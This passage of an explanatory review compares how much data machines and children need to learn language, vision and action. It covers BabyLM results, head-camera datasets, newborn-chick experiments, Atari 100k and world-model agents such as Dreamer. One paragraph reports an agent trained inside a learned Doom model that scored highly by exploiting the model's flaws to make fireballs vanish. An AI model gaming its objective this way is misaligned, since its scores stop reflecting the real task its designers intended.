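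Adding pictures has been even less successful, but the trials were a poor test of whether children benefit from seeing. The organisers' corpus with 2.9 million images still had 100 million words, but half were captions, so the model got only half as much conversation and other ordinary text. The organisers' own models also relied on DINO, a program other researchers had already trained, to process the images. The organisers left DINO unchanged, so their models didn't learn to see from these images.

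No entry beat the organisers' own picture models in 2024. The only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on tests with images, compared with about 49 for the organisers' models. Another group at that year's workshop did beat those models, using a network that adjusted how much it relied on the picture for each word. The group blamed part of the poor results on the form in which the organisers had supplied the images, which suggests problems with the implementation. But even a perfect implementation would have tested captioned photographs, which are very different from a child's view of someone filling a kettle while talking about tea.

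The 2025 trials of interaction used another language model in place of a parent. In the organisers' version, the learner wrote the second half of a passage, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters corrected it, and the learner trained on the correction. The learner was then trained further to favour the corrected ending over its own. After 20 rounds it averaged 54.1 on the language tests, slightly below the 55.4 of the same type of network trained on ordinary text.

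The winning team used the Llama model to rate the learner's stories for coherence, readability and creativity, and raised the average only to 54.4. But with fewer than a million words of interaction, the learner got better at telling connected stories and keeping track of objects. In another study, training on better and worse replies from conversations between parents and children made a model better at choosing suitable replies but did not change its BLiMP and EWoK scores. So interaction may improve communication, which the main tests hardly measure.

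These trials can't show much about how children learn from adults. The Llama teacher couldn't point at anything or notice what the learner was looking at. A success also wouldn't show that human-scale data is enough, because the teacher had trained on trillions of tokens and passed on some of what it had learned. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers closed the separate tracks for pictures and interaction because too few people had entered and the results were disappointing. Entrants can still use either method in the main tracks.

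### Languages other than English

English is convenient for these experiments because its words change little and there is plenty of text for children. A Slovak verb has many more forms, so each one appears less often in a corpus of the same size. One team that repeated the BabyLM experiment in Slovak found that a tokenizer made for English broke words into too many pieces, which used up the model's limited training. Choosing a suitable tokenizer mattered more than changing the network or the order of the text. In Hebrew, a small model that took account of how words are built judged grammar competitively even with less data.

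The 2026 edition added a track in which entrants divide 100 million words between English, Dutch and Chinese. To keep the shares fair, the organisers adjust for how much storage the same content takes in each language. 100 megabytes of English correspond to about 105 of Dutch or 99 of Chinese. The text comes from a collection that covers 45 languages, though some have only a million words.

A separate competition for Chinese attracted 18 teams in 2026. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the winner of the language-understanding track, a model related to BERT, scored 60.99, while a GPT-2 entry scored 60.75. The large advantage that such models have over GPT-2 in English grammar did not appear in these Chinese tests. The English and Chinese tests differ, so the scores can't show which language is easier to learn.

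### Do the results refute innate grammar?

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints on what grammars they can learn, because the sentences they hear fit many possible grammars, yet they reliably arrive at the same complex rules. Linguists call this argument the poverty of the stimulus. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach, because they learn grammar without built-in constraints of this kind.

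One objection is that those models are trained on far more words than a child encounters. This doesn't apply to BabyLM models, and Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, argue that models of this scale are important for studying how people use language. The BabyLM models' scores on BLiMP seem to support Piantadosi. However, most of BLiMP tests common constructions, while Chomsky's argument depends on rare ones that a child may hardly ever hear.

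The classic example is turning a statement into a question. "The boy is hungry" becomes "Is the boy hungry?" A child could learn from this to move the first "is" to the front. But that rule turns "The boy who is crying is hungry" into "Is the boy who crying is hungry?" The correct rule moves the "is" in the main clause, so it depends on sentence structure, not word order. Many simple questions fit both rules.

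*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* collects several experiments on such cases. In one, researchers trained two kinds of network on about 10 million words of conversation with children and then on questions that fitted both rules. On new sentences where the rules gave different answers, one network followed the correct rule only 26% of the time and the other 15%.

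The same networks favoured the correct version in only 31% and 49% of pairs such as "Which article did you file without reading?" and "Which article did you file the report without reading?" On PoSH-Bench, a newer test of constructions that matter to Chomsky's argument, GPT-2 scored 65% after 10 million words of mostly child-appropriate text and 69% after 50 million. A child has heard roughly 50 million words by age five, and several studies find that children's grammar is already much like an adult's by then.

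The retrospective concludes that these models have not refuted the argument for innate grammar. That seems right, but as it also says, they haven't shown that innate grammar is necessary. Its PoSH-Bench scores are all for GPT-2, which was 11 points behind GPT-BERT on BLiMP with the larger corpus, so a better learner might score much higher. Children also have information that these networks lack. A child who asks "Is the boy who is crying hungry?" knows she wants to find out whether he is hungry, and that may help her work out which "is" goes at the front.

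The retrospective suggests that children and language models may learn in different ways. One reason to think so is that training on speech to children doesn't reliably help the models. After 4.3 million words, GPT-2 scored 61% on BLiMP whether it was trained on conversations with children or on Wikipedia. But this evidence is mixed, because on PoSH-Bench, training on 10 million words of more child-appropriate text gave a score of 65%, compared with 49% for the same amount of Wikipedia. A clearer difference is that children start to use "a" before "the", while models learn "the" first, perhaps because it is more common.

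A position between Chomsky's and Piantadosi's is that children might inherit only a bias towards certain kinds of pattern, like the one McCoy and Griffiths gave their network. This bias need not be specific to language. A single network that mastered these rare constructions from about 50 million words without innate grammar would show that such grammar isn't necessary. However many networks failed, we still wouldn't know whether they lacked a grammar or just a better way of learning.

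## What do machines learn from recordings of a child's life?

Most BabyLM models learn only from text, while a child often hears a word when she can see, and perhaps touch, the thing it names. To get closer to that experience, several groups have recorded what young children see or hear and trained networks on the recordings. The networks have learned some nouns, nearly all the speech sounds of English and a good deal about how objects move. They have done much worse when they had to use the same footage to learn both how to see and how to connect words with what they saw.

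### Sixty-one hours with one child

For *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021), infants wore a head-mounted camera for about two hours a week over roughly two and a half years. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of footage from one of these children, Sam, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage contained about 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances.

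Their program has two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the utterance, such as "roll the ball", was spoken during the frame, and less alike if it wasn't. Nobody tells the program which object a word refers to, but over many scenes "ball" occurs with balls more often than with anything else.

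To test the program, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures, and it chose the picture whose list was closest to the word's. One test used 22 words and frames from Sam's camera, and the other used photographs of 64 kinds of object on a white background. The researchers compared the program with CLIP, which learned in a similar way from 400 million captioned web images.

| Model | Sam's frames (% correct) | New photographs (% correct) |
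|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |
| Trained on Sam's footage, with frames and utterances wrongly paired | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Trained on Sam's footage | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| CLIP | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Classifier trained on labelled pictures | 81.6 | 90.7 |

When trained on wrong pairings, the program did no better than guessing, so it must have learned from which words and sights occurred together. It nearly tied with CLIP on Sam's frames, but it had the advantage of training on footage from the same home and camera. On the new photographs, it chose correctly more than half the time for only 16 of the 64 objects. The classifier's score of 81.6% shows that Sam's frames contained information that neither CLIP nor the program used. By comparing the program with the classifier, Vong and colleagues estimate that one labelled picture is worth at least seven natural utterances.

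Some of the program's mistakes are unlike a child's. People mostly said "hand" when Sam was playing with sand, so the program associated the word with sand. In Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, the researcher Eva Portelance points out that the study covered only nouns for physical objects, while children soon begin to learn verbs, sentence structure and abstract ideas.

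The researchers made the task easier by giving the program written transcripts, so it did not have to find the words in a stream of sound, and by letting it go over the material many times. Other choices made the task harder, since the program saw separate still frames, which show little of what a verb such as "pour" means, and couldn't point at something or ask. It also had only about 1% of Sam's waking hours and 225,000 words, which an average child in the Denver study would hear in 18 days. Its failures therefore can't show that a whole childhood contains too little data.

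*On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) repeated the experiment with the other two SAYCam children. The programs again learned to match words with objects, though their accuracy varied between children.

### Finding words in a stream of sound

The Princeton team behind the First 1,000 Days recordings began with the problem that transcripts avoid. Raviv and colleagues trained a separate copy of their learning program on the speech around each of eight children. It works as follows:

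1. The program starts from random numbers and receives the speech in the order in which it occurred, one day at a time.
2. A first network divides the sound into slices of 20 milliseconds. By guessing hidden slices from the sound around them, it learns to sort them into 512 kinds of speech unit.
3. A second network predicts the next unit from the ones before it. After hearing "bana", for example, it might come to expect the sounds of "na".
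4. When the second network can reliably predict a whole sequence, the program stores the sequence in a dictionary. The researchers count a word as learned after 15 correct predictions in different contexts.
5. At the end of each day, the program goes over speech from earlier days again and again, with a preference for recent ones.

After 24 months of recordings, the copy trained on the home of a girl called Coral (a pseudonym) had units that corresponded to 38 of 39 English speech sounds and had learned thousands of words. The researchers compared the programs' progress with monthly checklists on which parents marked the words their child understood. They measured when each child and program reached 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of a list of 649 words. The dates differed by an average of 22 days.

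The amount of speech mattered a great deal. With 10% of Coral's daily speech, the program learned none of the listed words in two years, and with 30% it learned 80. With 70%, it learned about 90% as many words as it did with all the speech. A program that fails on an hour or two of recordings a week may have too little data.

Repetition mattered as much. The program learned few words when it went over each day's worth of speech one to five times, and needed about 25 to 30 times to do well. For a baby who hears eight hours of speech in a day, 25 times would mean hearing it once and replaying it 24 times. That is 192 hours of replay at normal speed, so it would fit into a night only if the brain replayed speech much faster than it happened. Rats' brains replay experiences at high speed during sleep, but nobody has shown that babies replay nearly this much speech.

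The researchers adjusted three settings to fit each child's own vocabulary growth, so the 22-day figure isn't an independent prediction. One setting controlled when the second network began to learn in earnest, and they based it on the age at which the child knew about half the words. They also had to extrapolate some of the programs' curves, and the children's curves beyond 16 months, when parents stopped reporting comprehension. A stronger test would fix the settings in advance and predict a new child's progress.

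The largest simplification was replacing the recorded sound with synthetic speech. Software transcribed the recordings, and a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in clear female voices, one of them resembling the mother's. This removed background noise, overlapping conversations and the original tone of voice. The program also benefited indirectly from the much larger amounts of data used to train the transcription and synthesis software.

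The program also learns what words sound like, not what they mean. It may be able to predict the end of "spoon" without any information about spoons, whereas a parent marks "spoon" on the checklist when the child seems to understand it. Vong and colleagues gave their program the words and had it learn what some of them refer to, while Raviv and colleagues had their program find the words but not learn their meanings. A child has to find the words in the original sound and also learn what they mean.

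### What does more footage add?

BabyView is a larger collection of head-camera video from Stanford and its partners. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes the first release, which had 493 hours. By 2026 the collection had grown to 2,701 hours from 51 children. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained programs like Vong's on the 2,441 hours with mostly English speech. That is about seven months of waking life, at their rate of 4,000 hours a year.

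Their best program scored 81.6% on photographs of 60 common objects from the same set that Vong's team had used, again with four pictures to choose from, but its vision network had already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. Programs whose vision networks had learned only from BabyView scored above chance but far lower, however much footage they had for learning words. The researchers also tested the programs on frames from the children's cameras, in case the tidy photographs had favoured the web-trained network, and the program with that network still did best.

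Footage from many homes was no better than the same amount from one or a few children. It mattered much more whether people were talking about something the camera could see. Another AI model classified only 10% of utterances as referring to something visible in the frame, though human checks suggest the true figure is about 16%. When Frank and colleagues trained their best program on that 10% alone, its score rose to 88.8%. For learning these nouns, the other 90% of the data was useless or slightly harmful. A child has no such model to help her, but she may find many of the useful moments by noticing what a speaker is looking at or pointing to.

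The program also improved more gradually than children do. One-year-olds know few of these words, although they have already had more hours of experience than the whole BabyView collection contains. With its borrowed vision, the program is ahead of them for the same number of hours. Children's learning then speeds up sharply during their second year. This may be because their memory, attention and understanding of other people improve, which makes each later hour of experience more useful.

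A benchmark from Meta and academic partners rules out borrowed vision. In *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), entrants may train only on an earlier release of BabyView with 863 hours of video. The main test has about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence, and guessing scores 50%. The researchers trained two kinds of network on BabyView and, for comparison, on similar amounts of other material:

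| Training material | Network that matches pictures with text (%) | Network that writes captions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Head-camera video from adults | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| Captioned photographs, three quarters wrongly paired | 61.2 | 50.9 |

Web-scale models scored between 79% and 93%. The networks trained on BabyView did little better than guessing, partly because the benchmark includes rare words and grammar, which makes it harder than a test on common objects.

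Lin and colleagues blame the weak match between speech and sight. On their scale, where 0 means the real pairs match no better than random ones, BabyView scores about 0.01 and the captioned photographs 0.92. Wrong pairings lowered the scores, but the matching network still reached 61.2% with three quarters of the captions misplaced, well above its result on BabyView. Something else about the footage must also make it hard to learn from. Blur and clutter are a likely cause, since the experiment by Frank and colleagues also suggests that learning to see is a large part of the problem.

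Pictures didn't help the networks learn language either. After the two networks trained on pictures as well as text, their scores on text alone fell, from 72.4% to 71.4% for one and from 58.8% to 54.6% for the other. So the use of captioned photographs doesn't fully explain BabyLM's disappointing results with pictures. These results still don't show that seeing is useless to children, because today's methods may make poor use of pictures.

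### Learning how things move

Another Stanford experiment got much more from the same footage by changing the learning method. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a simple world model on pairs of frames less than half a second apart. The network receives the whole first frame but only a tenth of the second frame, in small scattered patches, and must predict the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, so the network can use the patches to infer how those things have moved.

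The researchers then get answers from the network by editing its input. To find the edges of a cup, for example, they move a small patch of the cup and check which other parts of the picture the network moves with it. To judge distance, they give it views from two slightly different positions, like those of a person's eyes, and measure how far each point shifts between the two views.

After 868 hours of BabyView, or about three months of waking experience, the network correctly identified the more distant of two points more than 90% of the time. It found the outlines of objects about as well as some systems that had learned from human-labelled images, though not as well as the best. Results were similar after only 132 hours from a single child, even when the network went through that footage just once, roughly in the order it was recorded.

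The network also scored close to 100% on most parts of a simple physics test, which included predicting what happens to an object when a hand moves the one beneath it. This result is less impressive because the researchers gave the network the hand's final position and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was.

Two established methods, DINOv3 and V-JEPA2, did worse on most of these tasks after training on the same footage. So a shortage of data was not the main obstacle for this kind of vision. The comparison is slightly unfair because neither method has a built-in way to answer such questions, and the researchers had to devise one. When they varied the training and the way of getting answers separately, both affected the results.

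The editing procedures are a kind of prior, because people wrote them instead of having the network learn them. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have given children something similar, since procedures this short would fit into a small genome. The network doesn't learn what anything is called, and with only two frames, it can't track a toy that disappears behind a sofa. This kind of vision has yet to be combined with a program that learns words.

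*Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (Orhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that models can also learn categories from one child's footage. After training on that footage, general-purpose video networks could learn to recognise kinds of action from a few labelled examples.

### How much looking does object recognition take?

Emin Orhan of New York University has published two very different estimates of how much human-like visual experience machines would need to match people on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021) estimated that existing methods would typically need between a million and a billion years. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023)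 reduced the estimate to 2.3 years.

The estimates differ because the first study increased only the amount of video, while the second also used larger networks and sharper images. For the second, Orhan trained 78 networks on up to 4,971 hours of video and fitted this formula to the results:

accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d the number of parameters and r the number of pixels in each image. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of the video adds only a fixed amount to the accuracy, so increasing only the video still gives an estimate of 1 million to 100 million years for the smallest network in the second study. A larger network with sharper images gains more from every doubling, because the three brackets multiply.

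The best network that Orhan trained had the right category among its first five guesses 71.4% of the time, compared with at least 90% for people. Increasing the video, parameters and pixels fourfold would raise the network's score to 93.6%, according to the formula. Both figures rely on about 26,000 labelled photographs to teach the category names. With half as many, which matches the number available in the human experiment, the projection is only 83.5%.

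The 2.3-year figure also assumes watching 24 hours a day. At 4,000 waking hours a year, a child would take five years to see the 20,000 hours of video, which is still a plausible amount of experience. On a harder test with distorted images, the formula predicts that a model would need about 124,000 hours to come within two points of human performance, or 31 years at the same rate. Most of the footage also wasn't a child's, since about three quarters came from adults wearing head cameras and an eighth from films.

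### Newborn chicks and networks in the same room

Nobody can record everything a child sees, so when a network does worse than a child, the missing experience could be the reason. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University avoids this problem by studying newborn chicks. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021) explains that chicks can walk on their first day and need no parents, so researchers can control what they see from the start.

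The chicks hatched in darkness, and each lived alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual shape turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed that shape from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar shape. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so the researchers counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar shape. The chicks recognised it across all 11 new ranges of viewing angles, even though a change of angle could alter the image more than a change of shape.

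Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and moved a virtual animal around it to collect 80,000 images. They trained networks, starting from random values, to give similar descriptions to images seen within 0.3 seconds of each other. With enough images, the networks did as well as the chicks or better, except that the smallest network did worse than the others.

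This design is better controlled than the child recordings, because the researchers know the chick's whole visual history and train the network on images of the same surroundings, without any web data. The chick still has whatever evolution built into its brain, while the network starts with no knowledge of objects. The network's success suggests that recognising an object from a new angle doesn't require inborn knowledge of objects.

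The chicks and the networks took slightly different tests, though. A network can't approach a screen, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled images of both shapes, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of view. The chicks had no labels and had never seen the second shape before the test. With labelled images from only one range, the networks still did about as well as the chicks, and a version without any labels scored above chance. The chicks' scores may also understate what they could see, since they also depend on how much a chick wanted to stay near its shape.

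It is also unclear whether the chick or the network used less data. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images in its first day, if its brain learns from one every tenth of a second and it sleeps half the time. At that rate, a chick would see 3 million in a week. The network had only 80,000 images but went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million viewings. The chick also chose where to go and what to look at, while the researchers prepared the network's images in batches, so the experiment can't show how much an animal gains by choosing its own data.

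## Can machines learn to act from a few hours of practice?

Learning to act is harder than learning to recognise objects, because the learner also has to discover which actions lead to good results. Some programs can now learn simple video games from about two hours of play, roughly as much practice as the person whose scores they are compared with. They still fail at games that rarely give points, and none has learned to drive from as little experience as a teenager needs.

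### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward, such as points in a game. Its goal is to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after that, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 5% of an immediate one. A program that starts from random numbers has to find its first rewards by chance and then determine which earlier actions earned them, which usually takes a great deal of practice.

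AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program in Bouchard's argument, is an extreme case. The 971,000 human games it imitated come to about 18 years of play at ten minutes each. Knoche estimates from the number and speed of the training processes that its games against itself lasted 13,300 years, well below Bouchard's figure of 60,000. DeepMind fitted this into 44 days by running many copies of the game at once, which nobody can do with a single real car or robot arm.

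### How a world model saves experience

A person can see that a cup on the edge of a table might fall without having to knock it off. A program with a world model can likewise try out an action in its own prediction of what will happen. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a program that learns in this way:

1. It plays for a while and stores the screens, actions and rewards.
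2. One network reduces each screen to a compact set of numbers. Another learns to predict the next set, and any reward, from the current set and an action.
3. Before each move, the program tries several sequences of actions in this predicted world. It scores a sequence by adding up the predicted rewards and an estimate of the rewards that would follow.
4. It makes the most promising move, and training makes it favour similar moves in future.
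5. It also returns to old recordings with its improved world model and works out what it should have done.

A few seconds of real play can therefore provide a lot of practice. The world model also learns from every screen, including the many where the player scores nothing.

However, a program that practices in an inaccurate world model can learn tactics that don't work in the real environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a program entirely inside a learned version of the shooting game Doom. The program got a high score by making the enemies' fireballs disappear, which is impossible in the real game. EfficientZero V2 reduces this risk by relying more on real rewards early in training, when its predictions are least accurate.

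### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of learning from little practice is Atari 100k, which uses 26 video games from the 1970s and 1980s. A program may take 100,000 actions in each game. Each action lasts four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so this is about 1.85 hours of play. Researchers then convert the program's score to a common scale:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

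Random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1. The baseline comes from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, so it is far below the best human play. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that programs described as "superhuman" on Atari fall well short of human world records.

EfficientZero V2 has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, both above the baseline. But it beats the human on only 15 of the 26 games, as these examples from Wang and colleagues show:

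| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The mean doesn't reflect the failures well because a program can beat the baseline by any amount but can hardly score below 0. Breakout and Demon Attack alone add about one point to the mean, as much as human-level play on all 26 games would. The median doesn't reflect them well either, since the program beat the baseline on 15 games and the median would be above 1 even if it scored 0 on the other 11.

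Later programs have not clearly done better. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the best. *Simulus* (2025), another program with a world model, has a median score of 0.98. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports a median of 1.05 and better-than-human scores on 14 games. These are the best results in its own comparison, which leaves out EfficientZero V2.

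Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the outputs of five networks. This raised the mean of the middle half of scores from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. Making a single network five times larger lowered the mean from 0.84 to 0.72.

Knoche notes that the human baseline beats every program in Wang's comparison on nine games. Most of these involve mazes, rare rewards or patient timing, whereas the programs do best in fast games with frequent points. In Private Eye, the player is a detective who must find clues around a city and return stolen goods. A person can guess from the pictures what to do, and hiding such cues slowed people down a lot in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues. A program that has hardly ever scored gets little help from its world model, because it has little basis for choosing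 among the futures the model predicts.

The test even leaves out some of the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives as an example of a game with long stretches without reward. The 26 games it includes supposedly don't require advanced exploration or memory. Even so, the successes are impressive, because the program started from random numbers, while the human had a lifetime's experience before the two hours of practice.

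### Rewards for curiosity

One remedy for rare rewards is to give the program extra reward for finding something new. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 used such rewards, among other methods, to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in a larger Atari set, including Private Eye. But it needed tens of billions of frames, while Atari 100k allows 400,000.

In a more direct test, Tinker, Tani and Toya of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology trained simulated robots to follow short commands. According to Herald Business's report on their 2026 paper in *Science Advances*, some robots received a reward only for completing a command. Others also received rewards for making wrong predictions and for moving in new ways. After 60,000 rounds of training, the robots without the extra rewards succeeded 41% of the time, and those with them succeeded 85% of the time. Partway through training, the more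 successful robots had ignored their tasks and wandered about as if playing, which seems to have given them useful experience.

In a follow-up, the researchers gave some commands a misleading meaning, so that "look at the magenta pillar" meant to approach it. Performance fell and then recovered in nine of ten robots, much as children may switch from "went" to "goed" before they learn the exception. The robots averaged 74% success on commands they had never practised but only 51% on the misleading ones, with individual robots ranging from 5% to 90%.

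This provides some of the missing evidence for the idea that inborn rewards help children learn from less data. However, the robots had only six actions, six colours and five objects, which make 180 combinations. They practised for 60,000 rounds, or more than 300 per combination, and a toddler needs far less practice than that to fetch a blue cup.

### What if the program has already learned from text?

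Programs that learn Atari games usually start with no prior training, while the best language models have already been trained on trillions of tokens. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of system with 32 people on 12 unfamiliar games. Coloured squares replaced recognisable objects, so players had to discover the rules by moving around and touching things. The language models' prompts contained a written description of each screen and the history of the game, so the models had to learn in context.

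The best language models won their first game on each level after about as many steps as people did. EfficientZero V2 needed orders of magnitude more, although once it had learned a level, it could win in almost as few steps as a person. People solved 75% of the levels, and the language models solved between 11% and 65%, depending on the model. The language models had some help, since their instructions described how such games generally work and hinted at how to find the rules.

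In-context learning can therefore be about as fast as human learning, but only after pretraining on far more text than a person ever reads. It is also less useful in fast games. In *AtariBench* (2026), programs trained specifically on each game beat leading image-and-text models on 14 of 16 Atari games.

Learning a world model during play has so far helped only a little with unfamiliar games. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tested this on 25 puzzle games. Its score squares the ratio of a person's number of actions to the program's, so a program that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% of the credit for a level. Adding a world model to a program that explored the games raised its score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 100.

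### Minecraft without playing

In Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground before finding a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to do this, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds without human examples. It needed up to 100 million steps of live play, which is about 1,400 hours at 20 steps a second.

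Its successor, Dreamer 4, found diamonds without any live practice. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of recordings that people had made while playing. They trained it in three stages:

1. The program learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. It learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would achieve goals such as making a tool.
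3. It practised inside its own predictions, and training strengthened the actions that it expected to achieve those goals.

The researchers then tested it in 1,000 games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found diamonds in only 0.7%. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest items. The researchers also helped it plan by giving it a fixed sequence of intermediate goals. An earlier OpenAI program, which learned from 270,000 hours of video, rarely got beyond making sticks.

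Dreamer 4 still needed more hours of recorded play than DreamerV3 needed of its own play. Its main advantage is that it didn't have to make its early mistakes in the real game, which would be valuable for a robot that could damage itself or hurt someone. The recordings were also more helpful than random play, since they showed competent people completing tasks.

Most of the recordings didn't need to include the players' actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 hours, the program predicted their effects nearly as well as with all 2,541. It could even predict much of what actions would do in parts of the game where it had been trained only on video without actions. So a machine might learn how the world works mostly by watching, then need only a little practice to connect its own actions with what it has seen. But the program kept less than ten seconds of the game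 in memory at a time, and nobody has shown that the method works this well in the real world.

### Does imagined practice count as data?

EfficientZero V2 seems about as sample-efficient as a person on some games, but only if its imagined play isn't counted. Byrnes objects to leaving out imagined play when comparing machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, which played about 40 million games against itself. If somebody showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could play the rest "in its head", he would find that interesting but would still care about the 40 million.

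People imagine things too, and some commenters reply to Byrnes that the brain may do a lot of unconscious practice, as when people dream about Tetris after playing it for hours. Byrnes doubts this, because he thinks replaying a memory involves so much of the brain that a person would usually be aware of it. Sleeping rats do replay experiences rapidly, but nobody knows how much practice people get this way.

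It makes sense for engineers to count only practice in the real world, since real driving is slow and dangerous while imagined driving takes only computing time. But a comparison with human learning should count imagined practice too. On simulated robot tasks, EfficientZero V2 imagines 32 situations before each action. At that rate, two hours of Atari would come with about 60 hours of imagined play, plus repeated study of old recordings. That is more time than most people would spend on Pong, but far less than AlphaStar's thousands of years of play.

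### Robots that learn from a few examples

Real robots can sometimes learn quickly too. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues at Berkeley put an earlier version of Dreamer on a four-legged robot, which learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour without a simulator. In 2023, Tony Zhao and colleagues at Stanford taught a pair of robot arms delicate jobs, such as putting a battery into a remote control, from about ten minutes of demonstrations per job. The arms succeeded 80 to 90% of the time on several jobs.

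In 2025, Edward Johns's group at Imperial College London taught a robot arm a thousand everyday tasks in less than 24 hours of a person's time, with as few as one demonstration per task. Their method assumes that most tasks consist of lining up the hand with an object and then making the right movement. That assumption suits many simple tasks, and it is another example of how a good prior can replace data.

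Narrow successes like these have not produced a robot that can do whatever a household needs. Patel says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, but that AI still can't do complex, open-ended work with the same machines after millions of hours of demonstrations. The comparison is uneven because the operator has a lifetime's experience of handling objects. Still, it shows that the robots' hardware is capable of much more than their software can do.

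### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example of the gap between people and machines. A teenager needs about 20 to 30 hours of practice to learn. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles using its supervised self-driving system. The table converts these distances to hours at an average of 25 miles an hour, and compares them with 20 hours of lessons and with 16 years of waking life, at 4,000 hours a year.

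| Fleet | Hours of driving | Multiple of the lessons | Multiple of 16 years of waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 8 million | 400,000 | 125 |
| Tesla | 400 million | 20 million | 6,250 |

Counting a teenager's whole life therefore removes most of the gap. Patel puts the rest at three to four orders of magnitude or more, which fits Tesla's total but is too high for Waymo's road miles. Neither total measures how much data the companies needed, because much of the driving was ordinary service or repeated what the system had already learned. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which the table leaves out.

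The two learners also have to meet different standards. A newly licensed teenager crashes more often than an experienced driver, while a company has to show that its cars are very safe before people will accept them. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show that a car causes fewer. But this explains the miles needed for testing better than the miles needed for learning. People become experienced drivers after perhaps 100,000 miles, a two-thousandth of Waymo's total.

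Knoche attributes much of the need for data to the computers inside the cars. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. If a synapse is roughly comparable to a parameter, the brain is more than three thousand times larger, and larger networks generally need less data. Both companies already let their systems practise in world models, so a lack of imagined practice can't be the reason. But only the finished system has to fit in the car. A company could train a much larger network in a data centre and use it to teach the small one, which should have reduced the need for data if size were the main problem.

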